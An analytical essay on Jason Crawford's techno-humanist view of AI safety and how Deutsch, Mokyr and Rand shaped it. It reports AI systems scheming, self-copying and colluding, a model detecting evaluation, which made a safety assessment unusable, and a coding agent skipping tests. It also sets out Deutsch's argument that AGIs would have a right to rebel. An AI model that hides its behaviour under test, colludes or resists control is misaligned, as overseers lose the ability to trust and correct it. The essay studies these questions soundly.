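# Deutsch, Mokyr and Rand as influences on the Roots of Progress view of AI

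## Jason Crawford's position on AI and the evidence for its sources

Jason Crawford, an American writer on the history and philosophy of technology, founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit in the progress movement. The movement is a loose community of writers, founders and policy people who want to understand and speed up scientific, technological and economic progress. Crawford holds that artificial intelligence brings real dangers, and that people can identify and solve them and direct the technology to human ends. Parts of this view resemble the ideas of three thinkers. David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, holds that problems are soluble given the right knowledge. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, explains modern growth by the spread of useful knowledge, meaning knowledge of nature that people can apply in technology. Ayn Rand (1905–1982), a novelist and philosopher, made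 human life the standard of value.

In the profile *Jason Crawford*, Crawford dates his fascination with progress to about 2016, when he worked in the software industry. He started a blog, The Roots of Progress, in 2017. In 2019 he wrote his first widely read essay, on why inventors took so long to arrive at the bicycle. That year the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison published the article in *The Atlantic* that gave "progress studies" its name, and Crawford soon left software to write full-time. By 2022 he had enough support to start a nonprofit. It now runs an annual conference, a fellowship for writers and a summer programme for school students.

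The main statement of Crawford's views is *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, an eleven-chapter book that he serialised in 2024 and 2025. Techno-humanism is his term for the view that science, technology and industry are good because they promote human well-being, and have no value apart from that. He wrote the book mainly for scientists, engineers and founders who want to understand the moral meaning of their work. The last chapter came out on 15 October 2025, according to the *Manifesto* page of his newsletter. That December, in The Roots of Progress' *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement*, he said that MIT Press would publish a revised version, which he expected in early 2027.

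Crawford's views on AI are his own, and the institute's fellows and conference speakers need not share them. In an early 2025 interview, Lux Capital's *Jason Crawford on The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he described a movement whose members disagree about a lot, especially politics. He thought they share a belief that progress is real, a concern for human well-being, and a belief in agency, the ability of people to choose their goals and act on the world to reach them. He rejected effective accelerationism, an online movement that supports faster technological development, because some of its manifestos treat progress as an unstoppable, independent force and an end in itself.

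### Solutionism

Crawford made his main argument about AI safety in 2023, a few months after newspapers began covering the risk of extinction from AI. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published on The Roots of Progress, he described the debate as splitting into two camps. Pessimists stressed the dangers, played down the benefits and wanted to slow or stop the technology, while optimists dismissed the risks. He wrote for readers who favour technology and whose first impulse is to argue against predictions of doom. He asked them to adopt solutionism, by which he means acknowledging the risks openly, helping to find them and coming up with a plan to solve them.

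His first reason is that safety is an achievement of progress. The world was already dangerous, and over a few centuries technology made it safer, though it also added new dangers such as boiler explosions and radiation. Seat belts are part of progress in cars and clinical trials are part of progress in medicine, and by the same reasoning safety mechanisms will be part of progress in AI. For a long time people learned safety from accidents, and Crawford acknowledges that this meant somebody had to die first. So he welcomes the more recent habit of testing before release. He also thinks it is rational for people who now live with very little background risk to demand more safety from a new technology than their ancestors did.

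Crawford thinks safety culture has gone too far, but he wants to reform it, not abandon it. He blames it for stunting nuclear power and stopping useful clinical trials, and he warns that people with sincere worries often find themselves allied with firms that want to keep out competitors.

Crawford points out that if AI controlled power plants, cargo ships and financial markets, ordinary software bugs could cause disasters. His case therefore does not rest on misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its makers or users did not intend. This makes the argument easier to accept for readers who find rebellious machines fanciful, but it leaves out the hardest case, a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. Engineers find and repair bugs, often after a failure, but such a system might conceal the fault or leave nobody able to repair it. The comparison with seat belts is a good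 reason to do safety work on AI, but a much weaker reason to expect that work to succeed, which is what the pessimists doubt.

Crawford's second argument in the essay, which he calls secondary, is political. He argues that technologists who deny the risks lose credibility with a public that is already worried, and that if nobody offers worried people a programme that lets development continue, they will adopt another. He feared a repeat of nuclear power, where by his account regulators approved nothing and progress stalled for decades. He preferred the American approach to self-driving cars, which has let companies develop and introduce them cautiously and gradually. This tactical advice would hold whether or not the dangers of AI are soluble.

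In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, Crawford lists rogue AI among the costs and risks of progress, beside pollution and carcinogens, and calls for investigating at the first hint of a problem. He distinguishes solutionism from techno-solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technological answer, because some answers come from law, education or culture. He gives the tests of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, as an example of foresight. Evaluators checked whether it would help with crimes or weapons, could copy itself to another system, or tended to scheme against its user. Crawford calls such outside testers the Underwriters' Laboratories of AI, after the American body that has tested electrical goods since the 1890s.

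Crawford does not claim that current safety efforts are adequate. Some critics say companies do too little for safety and others say they do too much. He allows that both could be right if companies focus their tests on minor risks and miss major ones. He closes by telling frontier researchers that they see the problems earliest and that it is up to them to judge when a technology is ready. This places a lot of trust in people whose employers gain from an early release.

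### Up into management

Solutionism concerns what might go wrong, while Crawford's account of AI's possible benefits centers on human agency. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, from the eighth chapter of the *Manifesto* (July 2025), he expects AI to do for mental work what engines did for physical work.

He illustrates the scale with a calculation. A labourer exerts about 100 watts and an American uses energy at a rate of about 10 kilowatts, so every American already has the equivalent of 100 servants working night and day. The mental equivalent would be computing power equal to 100 brains for each resident. Crawford assumes that one brain has a capacity of a petaflop per second (10^15 operations), that Nvidia's installed chips totalled 3.9 million petaflops per second at the end of 2024, that 40 per cent of this was American, and that the total doubles every ten months. The United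 States would then need a little over fourteen doublings and would reach the target in about 2037. Estimates of the brain's capacity range over several orders of magnitude, so the date is uncertain, but even a tenfold error would move it by less than three years because the doubling time is so short. A larger problem is that the calculation counts only hardware and assumes there will be software that can use it as well as a brain does.

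Crawford argues that people with so many AI assistants "will step up a level, into management". A software engineer will lead a team of virtual engineers, and a researcher will head a lab of virtual scientists. When AI can do those management jobs as well, many more people will be able to run companies because they won't have to recruit, motivate and placate a human staff. When AI can run the companies too, people will still own and govern them, in his account. Humanity will act as a board of directors for the economy, setting the goals and judging whether the AI systems have met them. People gain agency at each step because one person can carry out projects that used to need a staff and a lot of capital.

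Crawford says that none of this is automatic. He thinks people must question the advice they get, check facts for themselves and replace AI systems that perform badly. They should also audit systems that act on their own, and let AI agents blow the whistle on dangerous tasks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the best-known objection, which is that AI labour may become too fast, too large and too complex for anyone to oversee, so that people lose control without any single act of rebellion. Crawford answers that AI will also help people to cope, because one system can test another's code, check its references or argue against its plan, and people will do far more checking when it is cheap. He acknowledges that copies of one model might collude, so he wants a diversity of models.

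The answer is reasonable but incomplete. It requires someone to be able to tell that the checkers are honest and competent, which is the original problem applied to the checkers. Different models may also share faults if their makers train them in similar ways on similar text.

The word "owners" is a second weak point. Earlier in the same piece, Crawford suggests that capital alone may come to drive production, with labour no longer limiting it. In such an economy, a person who owns little capital has little to bargain with. Humanity as a whole could sit on the board only if ownership, or political power over the owners, were widely spread. Crawford's board image depends on this condition, but he doesn't argue for it.

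### Crawford's remarks of 2026

Crawford has tried the management model himself. In an essay of 4 March, Crawford (2026) describes six weeks of programming with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A year earlier, he had used AI to help write a script for charting his workouts, but had still directed the code in detail. This time he acted as product manager, and the agent built him a to-do app, a monitor for the institute's websites and an arithmetic game for his daughter. When he ran three or four agents in parallel, reviewing their work and choosing the next steps took all his attention. He saw the change in software engineers' work as confirming his prediction.

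Crawford's account of working with a coding agent fits the *Manifesto*'s idea of management, with a qualification. The agent talked him out of writing a specification, and after bugs appeared he discovered that it had not been writing automated tests, a very basic practice. He could correct this because he had spent almost twenty years in the industry, and he doubted that users without such experience could build an app of any complexity. He then predicted that within a year or so, whole teams of agents would design, write and review software for a client who brings only a vague idea. Such a client would get more done than before, but it is doubtful that they would be managing anything in the sense the *Manifesto* requires.

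Crawford's news digest of 20 February 2026 bears more directly on safety. He reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had found no egregious misalignment, but the result was poor evidence either way because the model so often remarked that it might be under test. Crawford relayed the journalist Dylan Matthews's verdict that this was very bad, without giving his own. The finding still matters for solutionism. A toaster behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the kitchen, but a model that can tell when it is being tested might not, which would make Crawford's comparison with Underwriters' Laboratories much weaker.

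*The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic, raised the possibility that failures of powerful AI will look more like industrial accidents than like a system determinedly pursuing a wrong goal. Crawford agreed that people had underrated the risk of such accidents. But he doubted that the finding would hold as models improve, because a more coherent system is better able to optimise the wrong goal, and he found the classic misalignment scenario no less worrying than before. In the same digest he relayed, without comment, Anthropic's finding that some users willingly hand their judgement over to an AI that goes along with it, a habit that his model of management rules out.

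These remarks differ in emphasis from the 2023 essay, which did not require readers to assume misalignment. By February 2026, Crawford was defending misalignment as a live concern against a more reassuring interpretation. He also came to see AI's economic effects as arriving sooner. In July 2025 he thought AI would probably take decades to transform most sectors of the economy, but by March 2026 he wrote that the transformation was under way in earnest and that law, accounting and consulting would follow software. He did not withdraw solutionism or the management model.

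### The claim in three parts

Crawford's position consists of three claims: people can understand AI, they can solve its dangers, and they can and should direct it. These claims are separable. Engineers might solve a danger by trial and error without understanding the system, as they often have with other machines. They might also understand a danger fully but fail to act because companies or states are competing. The claim that people should direct AI is a moral one about whose ends it ought to serve, so engineering cannot settle it.

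Crawford's claim that people can overcome future dangers varies in strength. In his profile he writes that whatever problems lie ahead, "we can solve them", because people have solved so many in the past. He was more careful in the Lux Capital interview, where he said that with enough effort people can probably solve them. There he also distinguished descriptive optimism, the belief that things are on the right track, from prescriptive optimism, the resolve to meet problems however bad they are. The more careful claim is easier to defend but less reassuring about AI, because a critic can agree that success is probable and still find the remaining risk intolerable.

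### Evidence of influence

A writer's own statement that he took an idea from someone is the best evidence of influence. A citation on a particular point is weaker evidence, because people often cite a good phrasing of something they already believed. Speaking at the same event proves only that two people are acquainted. Similarity between their views proves very little when the idea they share has been around for a long time.

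Crawford cites Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) for one important step in his argument, the observation that all triumphs are temporary because every solution creates new problems. He uses this point to argue that a new danger does not cancel the advance that produced it, and within a few paragraphs he applies the same outlook to AI. He does not cite Deutsch for the stronger principle that problems are soluble, which his profile supports with the historical record.

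Crawford's position on AI resembles Mokyr's work, but the texts examined here do not establish Mokyr as a source for it. The 2023 essay, the *Manifesto*'s sections on solutionism and agency, and the March 2026 coding essay do not mention Mokyr. Crawford describes growth as a feedback process that improves its own mechanisms, and he calls safety a triumph of "reason, science, and institutions". Both ideas would fit in Mokyr's histories. But when Crawford needs authority on long-run growth, he cites others, including the economists Chad Jones and Robin Hanson.

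Rand is absent from the same writings. Crawford has spoken to audiences of Objectivists, the followers of her philosophy, but this doesn't show what he took from it. The *Manifesto*'s stated aims, a moral defence of material progress and a heroic archetype for people to emulate, sound like her. A slightly closer link is a footnote in which Crawford says he heard the comparison of energy use with 100 servants from Alex Epstein, a writer on energy who was once a fellow of the Ayn Rand Institute. But he adds that the concept goes back at least to the designer Buckminster Fuller in the 1940s, which points to a source other than Rand.

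None of these writings names the three together, and Crawford had many other sources. He credits the economist Paul Romer with the term "complacent optimism", and he borrows an account of what will limit AI's effect on productivity from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Earlier writers also had similar ideas. Four centuries ago, Francis Bacon wanted knowledge of nature to relieve the human condition. The economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that scarcity prompts people to find substitutes. Crawford's forecast for AI has the same form, since he expects developers to find more training text if they run out and to write better algorithms if they run out of chips. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the interviewer at Lux Capital brought up as a fellow traveller of the movement, drew on Deutsch in his defence of reason, science and humanism, *Enlightenment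 Now* (2018). Crawford could have picked up one of Deutsch's ideas through Pinker, or come to it through his own reading on steel, bicycles and vaccines.

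## David Deutsch: can every problem with AI be solved?

Deutsch's optimism rests on a theory of knowledge set out in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people guess how some part of the world works and then look for mistakes in the guess by argument and experiment, rather than deriving theories from observation. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he traces all new knowledge, including a child's knowledge of language, to this alternation of conjecture and criticism.

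Deutsch thinks the best guesses are explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that they would no longer account for the facts if their details were changed. His example is the seasons. A Greek myth blamed winter on the goddess Demeter's sadness while her daughter was in the underworld. A storyteller could swap in another goddess or motive, and the myth would fit the facts just as well. The modern explanation relies on the tilt of the Earth's axis. A different tilt would imply the wrong seasons, so very little in the explanation can be changed.

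Deutsch claims that any physical transformation is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. He argues that if people could never bring about some transformation, whatever they knew, this would itself be a regularity of nature, which only a law could explain. He concludes that all evils come from insufficient knowledge, a claim he calls the principle of optimism. He also holds that people can create the missing knowledge because they are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand. This argument relies on the theory of computation, in which any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other if it has enough time and memory.

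Deutsch does not predict that every soluble problem will be solved. In the book's introduction, quoted in Brain Pickings' *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he writes that progress has no necessary end but needs certain conditions to begin. He thinks people could innovate for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress because their cultures suppressed new ideas. By his own account, then, universal explainers can leave soluble problems unsolved for a very long time.

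### What Crawford takes from Deutsch

Crawford uses Deutsch most in "The Problem-Solving Animal", the seventh chapter of the *Manifesto* (June 2025). The opening part, published on The Roots of Progress, is about running out of resources. Crawford argues that no resource is natural, since iron ore is useless to people who cannot smelt it. He quotes Deutsch on early humans who died of cold on top of the means of making a fire. The weather killed them, but "the deeper explanation is lack of knowledge". He also borrows Deutsch's attack on sustainability and his contrast between a pessimistic view of people as wasters and an optimistic view of them as problem-solvers.

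The part of Crawford's chapter *Problem-solving is fundamental to human nature* that matters most for AI does not mention Deutsch. It gives two reasons for expecting solutions to turn up. First, the space of possibilities is enormous. Chemists could in principle make more than 10^60 small molecules, while the largest databases list about 10^8. The numbers of possible computer programs, neural networks and legal codes are also unimaginably large. Second, this space has a structure that intelligence can exploit. Blind search would be hopeless. Even with a planetful of chemists around every star in the observable universe, each testing a molecule every nanosecond, the small molecules alone would take over a hundred billion years. But biologists who understood enzymes could move a gene from a bacterium into wine yeast and remove a sour acid, without trying yeasts at random.

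This is close to Deutsch's view, but Crawford says that the proof is in humanity's track record. Deutsch, like Popper, denies that past successes are in themselves a reason to expect more. Both would want an explanation of the successes, which Crawford's two reasons partly provide. The record is also a biased sample, since nobody would be here to compile it if an earlier problem had killed everyone.

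In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, recorded in late 2023, Pinker sums up Deutsch's outlook as the view that problems are inevitable, problems are solvable, and solutions create new problems. Crawford credits Deutsch only with the last of these ideas. Deutsch likely also influenced Crawford's view on whether problems are solvable, but Crawford doesn't acknowledge it.

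### The argument applied to AI

In steps, a Deutschian argument about AI would go roughly like this:

1. The laws of physics do not forbid advanced AI that is safe for people.
2. Whatever the laws of physics do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge.
3. So there is some knowledge that would be enough to make advanced AI safe.
4. People are universal explainers, so they are able to create that knowledge.
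5. So the problem of making advanced AI safe is soluble.

Whether premise 1 is plausible depends on what "safe" means. If it means that engineers can guarantee an AI's conduct in advance, Deutsch rejects the premise for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that creates explanations as a person does. He writes that, without running such a program, nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think. If "safe" means creative but always obedient, he thinks the requirement is contradictory. If it means no more dangerous than a decent human being, the premise is plausible, because physics evidently permits decent human beings. But this is a modest standard for a system that might become much more powerful than any human.

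Crawford's possibility space surely includes some trillion-parameter neural networks that would serve people well, but it also includes many that would not. Engineers still need a way to tell them apart before they rely on one.

Premises 2 and 4 concern what people can achieve in principle, and neither specifies when they will achieve it. The early humans in Deutsch's story froze to death even though their problem was soluble and the solution lay under them. For AI to turn out well, someone must find the right knowledge, and companies and governments must use it, before an irreversible failure occurs. The five steps do not imply that this will happen.

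Deutsch's view that solutions create new problems makes it harder to solve every problem in time. Suppose each new problem carried an independent 1 per cent chance of irreversible disaster. A civilisation would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred of them, and no chance of surviving an endless series. To have a real chance of lasting indefinitely, it would have to reduce the risk from one problem to the next, quickly enough that the risks added up to a finite total. Deutsch dislikes probabilities of this kind, but the point does not depend on the 1 per cent figure.

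### Deutsch's answer on timing

Deutsch's main answer is to create knowledge faster. In an article on resources, Tupy and Deutsch write that the only bottleneck is how fast people create knowledge, and that nothing prevents people from improving that rate. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that unforeseen dangers will arrive whether or not people slow down, so a society needs the wealth and knowledge to respond. He expects open societies to respond better than their enemies because they tolerate criticism and therefore correct their mistakes sooner.

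Deutsch also thinks pessimists exaggerate how quickly the threat would develop. He told Walker that an AI could not improve its own hardware in a runaway burst, because that takes experiments, and experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. In the 2019 essay he adds that people could use better hardware to speed up their own thought. The point about experiments is a good objection to a takeover within days, but a weaker one to a takeover within years. Speeding up human thought would require technology far beyond today's aids to thinking, which might not arrive in time.

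Error correction works only if somebody survives the error. Deutsch recognizes this in general. A character in his book wonders whether the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes is the only moral imperative, from which all the others follow. A permanent loss of control to AI would destroy those means. His philosophy therefore seems to justify special caution about irreversible failures, even if it slows progress, although he does not draw that conclusion about AI.

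Crawford's best historical case shows what it takes to solve a problem in time. *Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism* describes how the chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 that population growth would outpace the wheat supply after 1931. Crookes called on chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. By 1913 Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had an industrial process, and by 1925 it supplied 36 per cent of the world's nitrogen fertiliser. But Crookes could count acres and bushels, name the chemical reaction he wanted, and give more than thirty years' notice. A famine would also have left chemists alive to keep working. AI researchers who worry about misalignment have no comparable measurements and cannot count on another attempt.

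Slowing down is one way to gain time. Deutsch accepts that there might be a case for a moratorium on some research, perhaps into making viruses more dangerous, but he warns that bad actors would ignore it if they could gain a military advantage. Crawford cites with approval the biologists who, in the 1970s, called for a halt to certain genetic experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. A pause is compatible with Deutsch's view that problems are soluble, provided that people use it to create the knowledge they lack.

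### Nielsen's challenge

Another worry, besides safety knowledge coming too late, is that new knowledge could itself be dangerous. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024), a physicist who like Deutsch worked on quantum computing, argues that a deeper understanding of the world gives individuals and small groups more power to do both good and harm. He asks whether science will eventually uncover "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap procedures by which a few people with ordinary training could do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks this likely under present institutions, and expects artificial superintelligence to hasten it.

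Nielsen points out that nuclear weapons would have seemed absurd to anyone who did not know the physics. Bringing together two inert pieces of metal, each small enough to carry, can destroy a city. Deutsch uses uranium to make the opposite point. He told Walker that nobody in 1900 would have guessed that the properties of the uranium atom could be used to generate plentiful electricity. Both men are right about uranium, so the example doesn't settle whether knowledge makes people safer overall.

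Nielsen's strongest support comes from Deutsch's own principle that everything physics permits is achievable with the right knowledge. If that is true, it includes any cheap weapon of mass destruction that physics permits. Deutsch can answer that people will also learn to defend themselves, and often they will. Nielsen notes that whether a technology is ruinous depends partly on which defences people have already built. But he also raises the possibility of "dominant" recipes, which are extremely difficult to defend against, whatever defences people have built. The only protection might be to stop anyone from discovering such a recipe, which would go against what Deutsch says about the growth of knowledge.

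Deutsch estimates that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society, which he takes as evidence that open societies are very good at raising people. In a world of eight billion, that rate still allows for about 80 dangerous people, which is tolerable if each can kill dozens but far too many if each can follow a recipe for ruin. He concedes something close to this when he says that nobody has yet worked out how to spread the Enlightenment to bad actors, and adds: "We will have to eventually, otherwise we're doomed."

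Nielsen admits that he offers no detailed argument that such recipes exist, and he thinks people's opinions on the matter depend heavily on intuitions from their training. Still, he identifies a gap in any optimism that focuses on misalignment. Even if engineers completely solved the control problem, a superintelligence that obeyed a doomsday cult could do enormous harm.

### Forecasts and the probability of doom

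Deutsch holds that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. Since the future of civilisation depends on discoveries, he thinks nobody can assign it a probability either. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he contrasts civilisation's future with Russian roulette, where the player knows the possible outcomes and no new idea can alter the odds. He told Walker that asking for a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI will destroy humanity, sets a trap. Anyone who answers zero is claiming that no evidence could change their mind, while anyone who answers one in a million will be told that this is much too high for the end of the human race and that any sacrifice is justified to avoid it.

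Crawford makes a similar argument without citing Deutsch. In June 2024 he and Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, debated how the progress movement differs from effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, he says that people in the progress community are more likely to invoke Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty that people cannot express as odds. When there are too many "unknown unknowns", as with p(doom), they refuse to give a number.

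Collier agrees with much of this. She thinks that p(doom) lumps together very different outcomes, such as human extinction and a future in which AI overlords keep people on Earth as if in a nature reserve, and that the numbers can give a false sense of rigour. But she does not accept that the risk is "fundamentally unknowable". She says most arguments for the risk start from observations of existing technology and concern the next few years or decades. Invoking Knightian uncertainty means saying that nobody can tell whether the world is heading for a technological singularity or for centuries of business as usual. A critic who says instead that the case against doom is overwhelming is making an empirical claim and has to defend it.

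Collier has the stronger argument here. Crawford later replied that such forecasts can age badly, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who once thought AGI might be needed sooner as protection against self-replicating nanotechnology. But Crawford and Deutsch both make forecasts themselves, though without giving probabilities. Crawford has predicted when American computing power will match a hundred brains per resident, and he expects AI to bring gains in agency. Deutsch told Walker that a slave revolt was the most plausible route to an AGI catastrophe and a runaway one of the least plausible, and he guessed that AGI was still a very long way off.

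A person can distrust numerical estimates of AI's existential risk and still take the risk seriously. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against using such estimates in government. Pinker defends making them as a discipline, citing Philip Tetlock's research, in which forecasters who put numbers on their beliefs and regularly updated them outperformed pundits. But these forecasters have succeeded mostly on questions whose answers are soon known, unlike the question of human extinction.

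If nobody can know what people will discover, nobody can know that they will discover how to control AI in time, so unpredictability counts equally against confidence in a solution. Deutsch's principle avoids this objection because he claims only that people can solve the problem if they create the knowledge. Crawford's claim that people will probably solve their future problems is harder to defend, because it is a forecast about undiscovered knowledge. He can support it with evidence about the present state of safety research, but then he has to accept the same kind of evidence from pessimists.

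### Free people or managed staff

Deutsch and Crawford differ most about what an advanced AI would be. Deutsch argues that anything able to create explanations must do so in basically the same way as humans, and so an AGI would be a person. He calls existing programs Totally Obedient Morons and says that an AGI would have to be the opposite, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". He considers building an AGI that could not help playing chess as immoral as raising a child without the capacity to choose a path in life. An AGI built that way would have a right to rebel, he argues, and he expects that sooner or later some would. To make AGIs safe, he proposes giving them full "human" rights and bringing them up as members of an open society.

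Crawford pictures AI systems as staff, with people as their managers and eventually as a board of directors. Deutsch has no objection to this if the systems are tools, but he would call it slavery if they were AGIs. He likes ChatGPT and thinks making ordinary AI safe is an engineering problem, as it is with driverless cars. But Crawford wants AI that can run companies and staff research laboratories, and by Deutsch's theory only a person, human or AGI, could do the creative part of that work. Crawford therefore can't accept all of Deutsch's theory of minds and still have people manage AI in the way he pictures.

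Pinker offers Crawford a way out by arguing, following David Hume, that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence, so a very capable machine need not want freedom unless somebody gives it that desire. Deutsch replies, using uranium again, that a machine built in 1900 that could not think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power, and that any fixed limit on ideas will eventually block a solution. Pinker accepts this for knowledge but asks why it should also hold for goals. Deutsch says that a creative system has to choose between lines of research, which requires values it can revise. This shows that the system must be free to change its mind about steam or solar power, but not that it must be free to stop wanting to generate electricity.

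Deutsch's alternative also has difficulties. Parents and schools have long experience with human children but none with minds that can copy themselves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that society could punish such beings. Deutsch replies that a copy would have to share its original's hardware and possessions, and that courts could impose fines. Fines might deter an AGI that accepted the courts' authority, but one strong enough to ignore the courts would be harder to deter.

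### Language models and the proofs of 2026

Deutsch's argument applies to present systems only if they are creative, and he has denied that they are. When Pinker mentioned a poem that ChatGPT had written about electrons, Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. He returned to the difference between understanding and pattern matching in a September 2025 podcast, which Sana's *David Deutsch* summarises. But according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to imagine a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

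AI systems have since done a lot of original mathematics. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. He called it a dramatic advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison 2026). Over a few weeks that summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted two longstanding conjectures and proved a third (Aschieri, *What Is Creativity?*).

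The mathematician Timothy Gowers was less impressed by the novelty. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports his view that such a success amazes experts at first, but on a closer look they find that a suitable specialist could have reached it with a small hint. That description does not fit the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the known approximate methods is computationally intractable in a standard technical sense. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new.

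This is creative work by any ordinary standard. The comparison with a calculator no longer holds, because a calculator's new number interests no one, while the construction settled a question that specialists had failed to answer for more than twenty years. Deutsch can still say that humans chose the problem and that proofs have a fixed test of success, as chess has checkmate. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) draws a related distinction between theorems and proofs, which are only the residue of mathematics, and human understanding, which is its real product. The proof therefore does not meet the standard that Deutsch accepted from Altman, which includes the choice of problem and the reasons for it.

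It does count against his claim that creativity and obedience are contradictory. Somebody set the system a problem, and it produced a new idea in response. This favours Pinker's view of AI as a tool and makes Crawford's virtual researchers more credible than Deutsch's theory would allow. It also undermines one of Deutsch's reassurances. He argued in 2019 that forcing a mind to pursue a single goal impairs its ability to overcome unforeseen difficulties, so a monomaniacal AGI would be less dangerous than people fear. But if a system can be inventive in pursuing a goal that someone else has fixed, it might be just as inventive when the goal is bad.

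## Joel Mokyr: what the history of useful knowledge says about making technology safe

Deutsch argues that people can solve any problem if the laws of physics permit a solution. Joel Mokyr asks why they solved so few until recently. Late medieval Europeans had heavy ploughs, windmills and eventually the printing press, yet incomes in England and Sweden barely grew from the early 1300s to the early 1700s. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) reports that incomes in many industrial countries have grown by almost 2 per cent a year since the early 1800s. Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining this change. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical model of growth in which new products drive out old ones.

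### Knowing how and knowing why

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to do something, as set down in recipes, drawings and instructions. Propositional knowledge is knowing what is true of nature and, ideally, why. It includes scientific theories but also catalogues of facts, such as which fertiliser suits which soil. Mokyr calls the propositional knowledge behind a technique its epistemic base.

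A technique can work even when its inventor knows little about why. Econlib points out that James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, a machine that spins many threads at once, by tinkering, without relying on any broader scientific principle. But inventors who don't know why something works have trouble improving it, because they can't tell promising changes from hopeless ones. They also have trouble foreseeing side effects and repairing faults, and they may struggle to persuade others that it works. In the nineteenth century, the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died after childbirth when doctors washed their hands. He could not explain why, because nobody had yet shown that bacteria were responsible. The Nobel Prize committee suggests that his ideas might have had an impact earlier if he had been able to explain them.

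Mokyr illustrates the theory with steam power in an interview for Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025). The first engines depended on three findings of seventeenth-century science: the properties of steam, atmospheric pressure and the possibility of a vacuum. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it with a spray of water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so the atmosphere pushed the piston down. The engine could pump water out of mines, although it turned no more than about 1 per cent of the coal's energy into work.

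Over the next century James Watt and others made much better engines without an adequate theory of heat. They could measure whether one engine burned less coal than another, but they did not know how much improvement was possible. Sadi Carnot, James Joule and Rudolf Clausius worked this out in the nineteenth century, partly by studying steam engines, and so created thermodynamics. In their theory, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is 1 − T<sub>c</sub>/T<sub>h</sub>, where T<sub>h</sub> is the absolute temperature at which it takes in heat and T<sub>c</sub> the absolute temperature at which it gives heat off. An engine that takes in heat at 100°C and gives it off at 20°C can turn at most about 21 per cent of that heat into work. Raising the upper temperature to 200°C raises the limit to 38 per cent. Engineers now knew what to aim for, and Rudolf Diesel, who understood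 thermodynamics, designed an engine that compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel.

Each kind of knowledge therefore led to more of the other. Mokyr thinks the steam engine contributed more to science than science did to the steam engine.

### Why growth continued after 1800

Economies had grown before 1800. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (2005), Mokyr describes how Venice, Spain and the Dutch Republic grew rich and then lost their lead. Early growth was mostly local, and wealthy places had to spend heavily on defence against their neighbours. It also came mainly from better laws, credit and trade, which bring diminishing returns, since a country that already has good courts gains less from improving them further. Technology can escape this limit because science keeps opening up new possibilities. The difference is large over time, since an economy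 growing at 0.2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to double, while one growing at 1.5 per cent takes about 47.

Mokyr accepts that many early machines of the Industrial Revolution owed little directly to science, but he argues that the burst of invention would have petered out without a growing body of propositional knowledge. He credits the Baconian programme, a plan inspired by Francis Bacon to gather knowledge of nature systematically and apply it to production. Its followers spent much of the eighteenth century "counting, classifying, cataloguing". They measured the properties of materials from iron to molasses long before anyone could explain them.

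New ideas also had to survive opposition. Mokyr describes a competitive market for ideas in which scholars across Europe tried to persuade one another, and a thinker who offended one ruler could move to another's territory. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), he lists four conditions for innovation: rewards for original people, open competition between ideas, freedom of movement, and a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent.

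### Objections to Mokyr's history

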